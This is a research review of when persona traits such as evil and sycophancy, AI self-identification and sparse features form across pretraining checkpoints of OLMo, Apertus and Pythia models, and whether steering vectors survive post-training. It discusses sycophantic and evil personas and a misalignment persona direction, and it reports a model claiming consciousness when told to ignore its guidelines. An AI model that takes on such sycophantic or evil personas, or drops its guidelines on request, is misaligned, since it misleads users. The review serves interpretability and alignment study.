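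The traits are first detected at 12.6 billion tokens, which is also when the model first writes well enough for the method to work. The team therefore treats that checkpoint as an upper bound on when the traits form. They could look for earlier traces by using the vectors from 12.6 billion tokens to steer the checkpoint at 8.4 billion. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) did something similar with finished models. It transferred a direction from a related fine-tuned model to recover one that the standard method couldn't extract. Alternatively, researchers could feed the same prewritten stories to every checkpoint. That would remove the need for fluent output, but it would bring back the word cues that let an untrained OLMo 3 separate harmful from harmless prompts.

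### What the judge rewards

Two people agreed with the judge on 91 percent of text pairs. The judge had scored one text in each pair below 20 and the other above 70, so these were easy comparisons. They provide little evidence that differences of a few points in the judge's scores are meaningful.

Some early texts suggest that the judge gives high scores too easily. In one, Alex has to say whether his manager's new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. After 21 billion tokens of pretraining, the steered model wrote that someone told Alex it was an improvement, that his clients were happy and that they loved him. The judge gave this text 79 points for sycophancy, although Alex doesn't flatter anyone in it. At this stage, the vector may represent little more than approval and good feeling.

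Steering also works unevenly, which the averages don't show. In a separate test on the finished base model, the evil vector raised the score by 11 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26. A result like this can occur if most continuations stay harmless and about one in eight becomes very evil.

### What post-training leaves

To find out whether the traits survive post-training, the team used the vectors from each pretraining checkpoint to steer OLMo 3 after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, which gives the final Instruct model. The table compares three sources of vectors. The first row for each trait averages the effects of all vectors from the first 84 billion tokens.

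| Trait | Source of the vector | Effect on SFT model | Effect on DPO model | Effect on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | first 84B tokens | 7.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| | base model | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| | the tuned model itself | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | first 84B tokens | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| | base model | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| | the tuned model itself | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | first 84B tokens | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
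| | base model | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| | the tuned model itself | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Humorous | first 84B tokens | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | base model | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| | the tuned model itself | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

Vectors from the finished base model clearly work on the Instruct model, which supports the idea that post-training builds on existing trait directions. Among the vectors from 12.6 billion tokens, only the one for sycophancy supports the broader claim in the paper's abstract that vectors formed within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining remain effective on the Instruct model. It raised the sycophancy score by 4.7 points. The evil vector from the same checkpoint raised the evil score by 0.09 points out of 100, which makes no practical difference. The increase is statistically significant, probably because the unsteered model scored almost exactly zero every time. Impoliteness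 vectors had no significant effect on the Instruct model until 2.97 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining.

The early evil vectors steered the SFT model by up to 12 points, so the direction wasn't lost when the model learned to follow instructions. At DPO, the effect shrank by two thirds for early vectors and by about half for vectors from the base model. The team concludes that post-training suppresses personas mainly at DPO and that reinforcement learning adds little. The results for evil and impoliteness support this, but early sycophancy vectors worked slightly better after DPO than before.

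*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* found that OLMo 3 became less likely to refuse during DPO, so the weaker effect on evil isn't simply due to more refusals.

In the table, the SFT model's own impoliteness vector raised its rudeness by only 2.5 points, while the base model's vector raised it by 20. The team attributes the small increase to the polite tone of the SFT examples, but the larger one shows that the model could evidently still be rude. The settings may explain the difference, since the team applied the base model's vector at layer 20 with c = 0.75 and the SFT model's own at layer 16 with c = 0.5. Or the SFT model may have written too little rude text to yield a good vector.

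The tuned models also received their test prompts in chat format, so scores before and after post-training aren't strictly comparable. The team reports no random controls for the tuned models, which matters most for the smallest effects.

### What a cosine of 0.3 means

The trait vectors changed considerably during pretraining, mostly early on. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the finished base model, and the similarity rose steadily over training. Vectors from neighboring checkpoints were much more similar to each other.

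In two or three dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 would hardly be worth reporting, since the angle is 73 degrees. But the cosines between random directions average zero, with a standard deviation of

1/√d

where d is the number of dimensions. OLMo 3 7B has 4,096, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Roughly 95 percent of random pairs fall between −0.03 and 0.03, and 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero. The early and late vectors clearly have something in common.

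Random vectors are a weak baseline, however. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two trait vectors from the same model can be similar without representing the same trait. Researchers can correct for this by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) did this for a direction linked to misaligned behavior in Qwen2.5, and the cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the instruction-tuned model's was still 0.31 to 0.32. Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't report a whitened figure for OLMo 3.

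A cosine of 0.3 also means that steering with the early vector mostly pushes activations in directions other than the final one. If the early vector has a length of 1, its component along the final direction is 0.3 and its component at right angles is √(1 − 0.09), or 0.95. If only the component along the final direction counted, the early vector would have about 30 percent of the final vector's effect. For evil on the Instruct model, that would be 3.4 points, but the measured effect was 0.09. For sycophancy, it would be 2.1 points, but the measured effect was 4.7.

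The difference between the two traits is consistent with how their vectors moved during pretraining. On a two-dimensional map of all the vectors, the one for sycophancy stayed near its starting point, whereas those for the other traits moved some distance before settling. The vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel, which suggests that they share a component, perhaps hostility.

### Different kinds of evil

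The kinds of evil and sycophancy in the model's texts also changed during training. The team used GPT-4.1 to sort the evil continuations by four motives from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, harm for an ideal, and sadism. The first was the most frequent, and sadism became more common early in training. Among sycophantic texts, avoiding a direct response to a problematic view became rarer, and emotional validation was rare throughout.

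The team links these shifts to the movement of the vectors, but the only evidence is that both happened over the same period. Sadism may have become more common because the model could write more elaborate scenes. The human check of the four motives was also small, with only six cases of sadism and two of wounded pride.

The vector also depends on how the researchers elicit the trait. For evil, they compared the descriptions of Alex with two other formats. In the dialogue format, the model continues a conversation after reading examples of how Alex talks, and in the narration format, it continues a story after reading similar stories. The researchers extracted one vector from each format and one from all three combined, then tested each vector on every format in the finished base model. The numbers are again increases in the evil score.

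| Vector extracted from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 12.8 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 | 12.2 |
| All three | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |

Every vector raised the score in every format, though the dialogue vector's effect on narration was not significant. The main results are therefore unlikely to depend on the phrase "If Alex". But small differences in the table are unreliable. The description vector raised the score by 11.2 points here, compared with 16.5 in the main series for the same base model and format. When the team repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the dialogue vector had the highest average instead of the lowest. The two judges produced nearly identical vectors, with a cosine of at least 0.93 for matching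 formats, so the ranking must have changed mainly because they gave the steered texts different evil scores.

For the same trait at the same checkpoint, the three formats gave vectors with pairwise cosines below 0.5. Several directions can make the model write evil text, and the extraction method determines which one is found, so pretraining apparently does not create and then preserve a single evil direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reaches a similar conclusion about Qwen2.5, where fine-tuning on bad code, medical, financial and sports data produced persona directions with mostly small positive cosines.

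### Apertus

The replication on Apertus 8B can't confirm the early onset, because the model's first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of its pretraining. Vectors for evil and impoliteness already worked at that checkpoint, while sycophancy vectors had no significant effect until 630 billion tokens.

On Apertus Instruct, late vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness had effects of nearly 30 points, about three or more times those of the base model's vectors on OLMo 3 Instruct. But no evil vector gained more than 9.2 points, and the last one gained 4.5. The team used up to twice the steering strength for early evil vectors as for late ones, so we can't tell from these scores how the vector improved over training.

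The effect of impoliteness vectors on Apertus Instruct jumped from 8.7 points at 2.1 trillion tokens to 29.4 at 2.94 trillion. On OLMo 3 Instruct, they first had a significant effect at 2.97 trillion, and the previous checkpoint was at 1.25 trillion. Both models seem to have changed after a similar amount of text, although Apertus was only a fifth of the way through training and OLMo 3 was halfway. This may be a coincidence, but it would be worth testing more closely spaced checkpoints between 1 and 3 trillion tokens.

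Apertus was easier to steer toward humor than OLMo 3, and its vectors moved less, as we would expect because its checkpoints start later in training. Sadism grew in both models, but indirect sycophancy declined only in OLMo 3.

### Is pretraining the place to intervene?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that developers should act on character traits during pretraining, especially in its earliest stages, because the representations form early and persist. They suggest filtering the data, changing the training method or changing the architecture. They didn't test any of these, and their conclusion doesn't follow from when the representations form.

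If a developer removes all cruel characters from only the first percent of the training text, the model can still learn the corresponding direction from the other 99 percent. Removing them from the whole corpus may make the model worse at recognizing cruelty, since a model can represent a trait without tending to show it. In the transfer results, the evil vectors that noticeably change the Instruct model come mostly from the later part of pretraining, so an intervention in the first percent would target a direction that barely affects the finished assistant.

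Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the training data. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short first-person reflections on values to about 10 percent of the training documents. Some models received them throughout pretraining and others only near the end. After the same post-training, a 3-billion-parameter model that saw reflections throughout chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than one that saw them only near the end. Late reflections worked at least as well for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

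This supports intervening during pretraining for some goals, but not specifically at the beginning. The early-start models received reflections until the end of pretraining, and no model received them only at the start. The benefit in moral dilemmas also depended on post-training examples that matched the persona in the reflections. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) concludes that adding text about well-behaved AI systems late in pretraining is efficient and effective.

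Researchers could test the argument about the earliest stages by training three models that differ only in whether the same reflections are added to the first, middle or last part of pretraining. Measuring persona vectors and behavior after identical post-training would show whether early changes to the vectors last and whether they affect the assistant's behavior.

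## AI identity in Pythia, OLMo 2 and larger base models

In the persona selection model, post-training refines one of the many characters that a base model can write. That character is an AI, its role is to help, and the model speaks as it unless someone asks for another. A model could learn these three things at different times, so we should keep three concepts apart:

- A concept of AI. The model distinguishes chatbots, robots and other AI systems from people.
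- A concept of an assistant. The model distinguishes characters whose role is to answer and help from other characters. A secretary fits this concept, but a killer robot in a film doesn't.
- Self-identification. When nothing in the text settles who is speaking, the model writes "I" as an AI assistant.

Evidence that a base model has a concept of AI isn't evidence that it identifies itself as an AI. If the model continues a story by having a robot say "I am a machine", it has some concept of AI, but it hasn't identified itself as a machine, just as a human author wouldn't by writing the same line.

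### Forty items at 66 checkpoints

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examines when models begin to describe themselves as AI systems. It follows Pythia-410M through 34 checkpoints and OLMo 2 1B through 32, eight of which are from midtraining. It also covers the SFT, DPO and Instruct versions of OLMo 2 1B. Pythia's training text, the Pile, dates from before transcripts of AI assistants were common on the web, whereas OLMo 2's includes some such transcripts.

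Šekrst fixed a battery of forty items before the first full run:

- Twelve are unfinished sentences, such as "As an AI language model, I don't have", for which the study records the probabilities of a few possible next words.
- Ten are claims about the model, mostly about its inner life, each presented in five formats with 25 continuations per format.
- Ten are sets of complete sentences, such as "I feel anxious today" and "I run on GPUs today", whose probabilities the study compares.
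- Eight are chat prompts, which only the tuned models received.

All of these measure outputs or token probabilities. The study doesn't examine activations, so it can show whether a checkpoint responds as an AI, but not what the checkpoint represents internally.

The ten claims give 1,250 continuations per checkpoint. The main measure is

ratio = continuations with a first-person AI statement / continuations with a third-person AI reference

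The ratio of first-person statements, such as "I am just a machine", to third-person references, such as "the chatbot replied", was 0.008 for Pythia, 0.058 at the end of OLMo 2's main pretraining stage and 1.95 for the Instruct model. From the end of that stage to the Instruct model, first-person statements rose from 1.8 to 33.8 percent of continuations, while third-person references fell from about 31 to 17 percent.

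Pythia produced only 62 first-person AI statements in 42,500 continuations. Šekrst read all of them and judged them accidental. OLMo 2 produced none at step 0 or after 1 billion tokens, but produced some at the next checkpoint, after 147 billion tokens. From then on, the number stayed between 6 and 45 per checkpoint and didn't grow with further training.

The size of the ratio depends on the prompts. Three of the five formats mention a chatbot, a system or "the model", which makes third-person references more likely. Changes in the ratio between stages are therefore more informative than any single value.

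### Depicting a chatbot and speaking as one

Most of the OLMo 2 base model's first-person AI statements don't show self-identification, because the "I" refers to a character in a story. Of the 765 such statements the model wrote during pretraining and midtraining, 74 percent came when it was continuing a story about a chatbot that had just been asked a question. When the model received the same question without a story, it wrote as an AI only 0.8 percent of the time.

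The base model can describe an AI and write dialogue for one, but it rarely writes as an AI itself. Šekrst argues that a lack of ability doesn't explain this, because the model's ability grew throughout pretraining while the rate at which it wrote as an AI did not. That is plausible for a model of this size, though a larger one might behave differently.

The depiction is also inconsistent. The story format produced 8,000 continuations across all 32 checkpoints, so the 74 percent means that about 7 percent of them contained a first-person AI statement. In the others, the chatbot usually answered without saying it was an AI, or said so in words that the study's search patterns missed.

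### The failed prediction

Contrary to Šekrst's expectation, OLMo 2 did not learn the standard denial, "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings", from the assistant transcripts in its pretraining data. At the end of the main stage, "feelings" had a probability of 0.0013 among six candidates for the word after "have", compared with 0.96 for "access". Its probability had stayed at or below about 0.02 since the first billion tokens. Midtraining didn't raise it, even though its data included instructions, but supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.25.

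To explain this, the study counted how often phrases occur per billion tokens in the training data of both models. For OLMo 2, it used Dolma v1.7, which is similar but not identical to the model's actual pretraining data.

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma v1.7 | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
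| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have access | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |

Šekrst concludes that the phrase was present in pretraining but too thinly spread to become a habit, and that fine-tuning installed it. (The preference data includes rejected answers, so its counts don't show that annotators liked the phrase.)

The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the SFT data, which is so much smaller that the phrase is nearly 10,000 times as dense there. Because the counts are close, the number of times the model was trained on the phrase can't explain much of the change. The SFT examples come later, lie closer together and put the phrase in the assistant's own turn, and the study can't separate these causes.

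Šekrst attributes the base model's preference for "access" to ordinary English, in which people often lack access to things and rarely say that they lack feelings. This is probably only part of the explanation, because "I don't have access" is 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings" in Dolma, but the model assigned "access" about 740 times the probability of "feelings". The phrase "an AI language model" at the start of the prompt may have raised the probability of "access" further, because machines in the training text often lack access to something. That would be weak evidence of a concept of AI. Replacing the phrase with "a plumber" would test whether it had this effect.

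The counts give weaker support to another of the study's claims, that pretraining text mainly depicts talking machines from the outside. Eight phrases like "the chatbot said" together occur 1,415 times in Dolma, while "I am an AI" alone occurs 1,795 times. Many of the "I am an AI" matches may be lines spoken by fictional robots, but the counts don't show who is speaking.

### What the chat template adds

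The jump from 0.058 to 1.95 overstates what fine-tuning did to the weights. The base model received plain text, while the tuned models received their prompts in a chat template. Šekrst therefore also ran the tuned models on plain text:

| OLMo 2 1B | First-person AI statements, plain text | First-person AI statements, chat template | Ratio, plain text | Ratio, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
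| End of main pretraining | 1.8% | not run | 0.058 | not run |
| SFT | 7.1% | 31.1% | 0.28 | 2.34 |
| DPO | 5.5% | 33.5% | 0.20 | 2.42 |
| Instruct | 5.2% | 33.8% | 0.17 | 1.95 |

With plain text throughout, post-training roughly tripled the ratio, and adding the chat template multiplied it by another eleven. The threefold increase may understate how much the weights changed, because plain text is unusual input for a model trained on chats. But self-identification in this model clearly depends on a format that marks the upcoming text as an assistant's.

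In *As a Language Model* (2026), Maczan made a similar comparison on eight pairs of base and instruct models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Given prompts that invite a model to talk about itself, the base models wrote disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in 12 percent of their answers. The instruct models did so in 36 percent without a chat template and 53 percent with one, so the difference in weights raised the rate more than the template did.

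The base models' rate of 12 percent is far above OLMo 2's 0.8 percent. These models are mostly larger, and their developers may have trained them on more text from the chatbot era. But one of Maczan's prompts asks the model to describe what is happening computationally as it responds, which strongly implies that it is a machine. The two rates also measure different things, because a response counts as a disclaimer only if it denies or limits the model's experience or abilities.

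Even with the template, OLMo 2 1B Instruct did not consistently describe itself as an AI. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a direct question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. A model can learn to call itself an AI in one kind of conversation without describing itself that way in others.

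### The Assistant Axis

For internal evidence, we have to turn to larger models and compare only the beginning and end of post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the instruct models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in the role of 275 characters, including consultants, pirates and ghosts, with five different instructions per character. Averaging the activations over the answers gave a vector for each role. They also collected answers to the same questions without an assigned character and defined

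Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the role vectors

For the second term, they used only answers in which the model fully took on the role and didn't mention being an AI. The axis was close to the direction along which the roles differed most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Reviewers, consultants and analysts lay toward the Assistant's end, while bards, ghosts and hermits lay toward the other end.

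Subtracting the axis steered the instruct models away from the Assistant and made them more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen normally named its developer when it was asked where it came from while playing an economist, but with this steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

The axis mixes all three concepts by construction. The default Assistant is an AI, is helpful, and is the speaker when nobody has assigned a role. Most of the characters it is compared with differ from it in all three respects, so the axis alone can't show which concept existed before post-training.

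Lu and colleagues steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, with axes taken from their instruct versions. They gave each model openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", generated 400 continuations per opening at each steering strength, and had another language model sort the results.

Steering toward the Assistant made the Gemma and Llama base models write more often as therapists, consultants and other people in supportive jobs. Religious and spiritual purposes became rarer. The speakers described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

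The team infers that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining data and that associations such as being an AI came later. The first inference is plausible, because a direction from the instruct model made a base model produce helpful human characters. This is good evidence that base models have a concept of an assistant, or at least of a helpful professional.

The evidence that the AI associations came later is weaker. On the web, the writer of "My job is to" is nearly always a person, so the base models were unlikely to continue it as a machine. With an opening such as "I was created to", the speaker could be either a person or a machine. A base model might also represent AI along a direction that post-training later changes, and an axis from the instruct model would not capture that direction. The result is compatible with a base model that has separate concepts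 of AI and of an assistant but hasn't yet linked them.

The team's second argument for an early origin is that when the base model was fed the Gemma instruct model's role-played answers, the roles varied along nearly the same main directions in both models. This similarity may come partly from the words, since both models read the same text and a pirate's vocabulary differs from a consultant's. Harmful and harmless prompts were separable even in an untrained OLMo 3 for a similar reason. Repeating the analysis on an OLMo model at step 0 would show how much the words contribute.

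### Self-related signals in finished models

Sparse features can separate the concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a finished assistant. They found one feature for chatbots and another for assistants in dialogue. The assistant feature also responded to a secretary and an interview host. Other features responded to robots, to AI that escapes human control and to writers who refer to themselves.

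When the team set the assistant feature to minus twice its usual maximum, the model answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a person who was there to help. The intervention removed the model's identification as an AI but kept its helpfulness. We would expect the opposite if the feature represented only an assistant's role. This is a single example, but it suggests that the concepts of AI and assistant had become linked in this model.

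Maczan also found an internal direction for disclaimers in three instruct models. With the template on, adding this direction raised the average disclaimer rate from 56 to 77 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 40 percent. With the template off, adding the direction restored disclaimers to at least the level the template produces. The random-vector control is unconvincing for Qwen 2.5 7B, because a random vector lowered the rate by 25 points, more than the 10 points from subtracting the disclaimer direction.

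In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mark part of a conversation as their own, which is different from tending to write disclaimers. They placed identical text in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system message. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations distinguished the assistant's version from the other two. Seven of these 13 models could also identify the message as their own, and no model without the internal difference could do so.

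In six of the seven models, the team replaced the values along eight directions per layer with those from the user's version. The models then claimed the message as their own at most 7 percent of the time, so they evidently use this information. But the test counts any text in the assistant's turn as "self", regardless of who wrote it. Twelve of the 25 models showed neither the internal difference nor the recognition, so a chat format doesn't guarantee either.

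Models have more difficulty recognizing their own writing without such a label. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), G. found that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct usually identified its own one-sentence summaries as its own, but did the same with summaries by its base version and those it had written while playing a librarian. It did so for only 5 percent of the summaries it had written as a pirate. It therefore seems to recognize the Assistant's style more than its own authorship. G. also cites earlier experiments in which base models could not recognize their own text.

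### An experiment on the public checkpoints

No published study appears to have followed a probe or sparse feature for AI identity through a series of pretraining checkpoints. The persona vectors of Moskvoretskii and colleagues come closest, but they represent character traits rather than AI identity. We therefore have outputs for OLMo 2 but activations for different models, Gemma and Llama.

Researchers could join them by measuring both on OLMo 2 1B:

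1. Write sentences that vary whether the speaker is an AI and whether the speaker is an assistant. A chatbot and a clerk could each help a customer, and a robot and a soldier could each guard a gate. Put every sentence in both the first and the third person.
2. Compute separate difference-in-means directions for AI and for assistant at each checkpoint, including step 0. Test them on words that didn't occur in the first set, such as "android", to catch directions that only pick up vocabulary.
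3. Give the model a question that leaves the speaker open, such as "Q: Who are you? A: I", and score its activation at "I" along the AI direction.
4. Run the story and plain-question formats from Šekrst's battery on the same checkpoints, always in plain text.

The score in the third step needs a scale that works across checkpoints:

position = (score of the open "I" − mean human score) / (mean AI score − mean human score)

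Both means come from first-person sentences with a known speaker. A position of 0 means a typical human speaker, and 1 means a typical AI speaker. If human speakers average 2 and AI speakers average 10, an open "I" with a score of 3 has a position of 0.125, which is close to the human average.

If the AI direction works on new words early in pretraining but the default speaker's position along it stays near 0 until fine-tuning, the base model has a concept of AI but doesn't apply it to that speaker. That would fit both Šekrst's outputs and the account of Lu and colleagues. If the position rises during pretraining while the model still writes as a human, the model would begin to identify as an AI internally before its text shows it. This would matter to developers who add text about AI behavior to pretraining.

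Steering would show whether the model can use the AI direction. If adding that direction from a late pretraining checkpoint makes the base model answer plain questions as an AI, and adding a random vector of the same length doesn't, then post-training could make the model identify as an AI largely by changing its default speaker. Adding the assistant direction instead should produce helpful speakers who don't present themselves as AIs.

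The checkpoints would have to be closely spaced. Šekrst's series has a gap between 1 and 147 billion tokens, and the early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson used could fill about half of it. Close spacing matters later in pretraining too. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that OLMo 3 and Apertus models switch back and forth during pretraining between treating facts about a persona as unconnected and treating them as one coherent character. In OLMo 3 32B, a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens generalized consistently better than one at 4.9 trillion, so comparing just two checkpoints could get the direction of a change wrong.

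## Sparse features followed through training in Pythia and other models

Unlike a probe or a persona vector, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might find features for harm or AI identity that nobody defined in advance. But to tell when a feature appears during training, researchers have to recognize it at different checkpoints, which is difficult with ordinary SAEs.

### Why separate dictionaries don't give a history

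Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on Pythia's activations at step 10,000 and another at step 20,000. Feature 812 may respond to plural nouns in one and to legal terms in the other, because the numbering depends on each SAE's random starting point. The researcher can try to match features by similarity, but many have no counterpart even when both SAEs are trained on the same checkpoint.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on the finished Pythia-70M with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When each SAE could use 64 features per token, 64 percent of the features had a match in both other SAEs. With 256 features per token, only about 3 percent did. So if a feature has no match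 at the next checkpoint, it may have vanished from the model, or the second SAE may have divided up the activations differently.

An alternative is to train one SAE on the last checkpoint and apply it to all the others. This keeps the feature numbering the same across checkpoints but assumes that early checkpoints use the finished model's directions. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches with a dictionary shared across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. The paper studied the readout (the matrix that turns the model's last internal vector into a score for every token), so the figures may differ for activations. Each dictionary in the table has 8,192 features.

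| Dictionary | Variance explained | Features used per token | Use across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 separate SAEs | 73 to 82% | 925 to 1,150 | no common numbering |
| One SAE from the final checkpoint | 79% at that checkpoint | 1,088 | fails on early checkpoints |
| One shared dictionary | 78% overall | 204 | one numbering throughout |

The shared dictionary reconstructs the readout about as well as the 32 separate SAEs, with a fifth as many features per token. This may be partly because He and colleagues trained it for three times as many passes over the data. It also has 403 million weights, as many as the separate SAEs combined.

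Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, studied when concepts for topics such as physics and law appear in Pythia-12B during training. They applied a dictionary from the final checkpoint to 25 checkpoints while the model read exam questions. Fewer than 3 percent of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99 percent were active at the end. The share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points from step 20,000 to step 30,000, then rose by 56 points by step 40,000.

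The team suggests that the model reorganized its features or that training temporarily became less effective. It seems at least as likely that the model's activations drifted away from the final dictionary's directions and then returned, since a model wouldn't normally lose a third of its concepts and regain them so quickly. Their SAE also activates exactly one feature for every question, even when the model has learned nothing, which may be why some features for philosophy and law appeared active from the first few steps.

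### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids both problems by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint and records each token's activation a(*t*) at one layer, where *t* is the checkpoint.
2. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E(*t*). The crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs and sets weak values to zero, which gives a single sparse code for the token: z = σ(Σ E(*t*) a(*t*) + b).
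3. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder matrix D(*t*), which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared code: â(*t*) = D(*t*) z + b(*t*).
4. Training adjusts all the matrices to minimize

loss = Σ ‖a(*t*) − â(*t*)‖² + λ Σ Σ Ω( z(*i*) · ‖d(*i*, *t*)‖ )

The first sum runs over checkpoints and the double sum over checkpoints and features. d(*i*, *t*) is column *i* of the decoder at checkpoint *t*, and Ω is a penalty that grows with a feature's contribution. Feature *i* is always entry *i* of the shared code, but its direction and strength can change between checkpoints.

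If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, a long decoder vector there only adds error and raises the penalty. Training therefore shrinks it to almost nothing. The length of the decoder vector, called the decoder norm, thus indicates how strongly the feature is present. To compare two checkpoints, researchers use the relative decoder norm:

relative decoder norm = ‖d(*i*, 2)‖ / ( ‖d(*i*, 1)‖ + ‖d(*i*, 2)‖ )

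Suppose a feature has the decoder vector (0, 0.5) at an early checkpoint and (1.2, 1.6) at a late one. The vectors have lengths 0.5 and 2, so the relative decoder norm is 2/(0.5 + 2) = 0.8, which means the feature is stronger at the late checkpoint. A value of 0.5 would mean it is equally strong at both, and a value near 0 or 1 would mean only one checkpoint has it. The vectors' cosine similarity is 0.8, so the feature has also rotated by about 37 degrees, which the relative decoder norm doesn't show.

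Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tested whether a feature's decoder norm reflects how well the model represents that feature at a given checkpoint. They trained probes to predict whether a feature would be active from each checkpoint's activations alone. The probes' error fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87.

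So the decoder norm tracks how well a checkpoint's activations predict the feature. But the shared code draws on all checkpoints, and the late ones may supply most of the pattern. Suppose the finished model has a feature for weapons. An early checkpoint could get a sizable decoder vector for it without representing weapons as a category, once its activations contain traces of words like "grenade". Traces of this kind made harmful prompts separable from harmless ones in an untrained OLMo 3.

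### When features form

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including 20 from before step 10,000, and dictionaries of up to 98,304 features.

Most features fell into two groups. Some existed in the random initial weights, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Before that point, the model mostly learned how often words and pairs of words occur, and its training loss approached the lowest value possible with those statistics alone.

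More abstract features tended to come later. Features that respond to the preceding token arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens), as did features that respond to a particular kind of context. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated at 0.31 with the step at which each feature peaked. Complexity therefore explains only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

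Once formed, most features were present in more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. That figure understates how long they lasted, because a feature that forms at step 1,000 can appear in at most 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66 percent. Their directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, then rotated slowly. A steering vector from before this point would therefore be unlikely to work on a later Pythia checkpoint.

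The onset near step 1,000 also appeared in two Pythia-160M models trained from other random seeds and in a GPT-2 model. It didn't depend on the text used to train the crosscoder, and halving the number of checkpoints only made the timing less precise. But the onset might still depend on the training settings, because in Pythia it comes shortly before the end of warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. To test such effects on the readout, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warm-up didn't change when readout features typically peaked. Raising the readout's learning rate sixteenfold moved the peak from step 128 to step 32, so the step at which a feature forms depends partly on the optimizer settings.

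### New to the model or new to the dictionary

A feature's decoder norm can rise because the model has learned something, or because a concept it already had now has its own entry in the dictionary. Ge and colleagues found an example of the second case in their largest dictionary, where three features all responded to long passages of repeated text, but each was present during a different period of training. Across the dictionary sizes they tried, almost exactly one such feature was present at each checkpoint after step 2,000, but in larger dictionaries it took more features to cover the whole run. Someone who looked at only one of the three would conclude that the model had suddenly acquired and then lost the concept. This splitting was rare and mostly affected features that are active in many contexts.

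The choice of checkpoints can have a similar effect. In a readout dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24 percent of features were strong early and then decayed. When He and colleagues fitted another dictionary to the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 percent. About a quarter of the original dictionary's features still decayed when the team looked only at later steps, so the drop wasn't just because the decay happened before step 256. The fading features that Ge and colleagues found in random weights may also depend on including very early checkpoints, though nobody seems to have tested this for activations.

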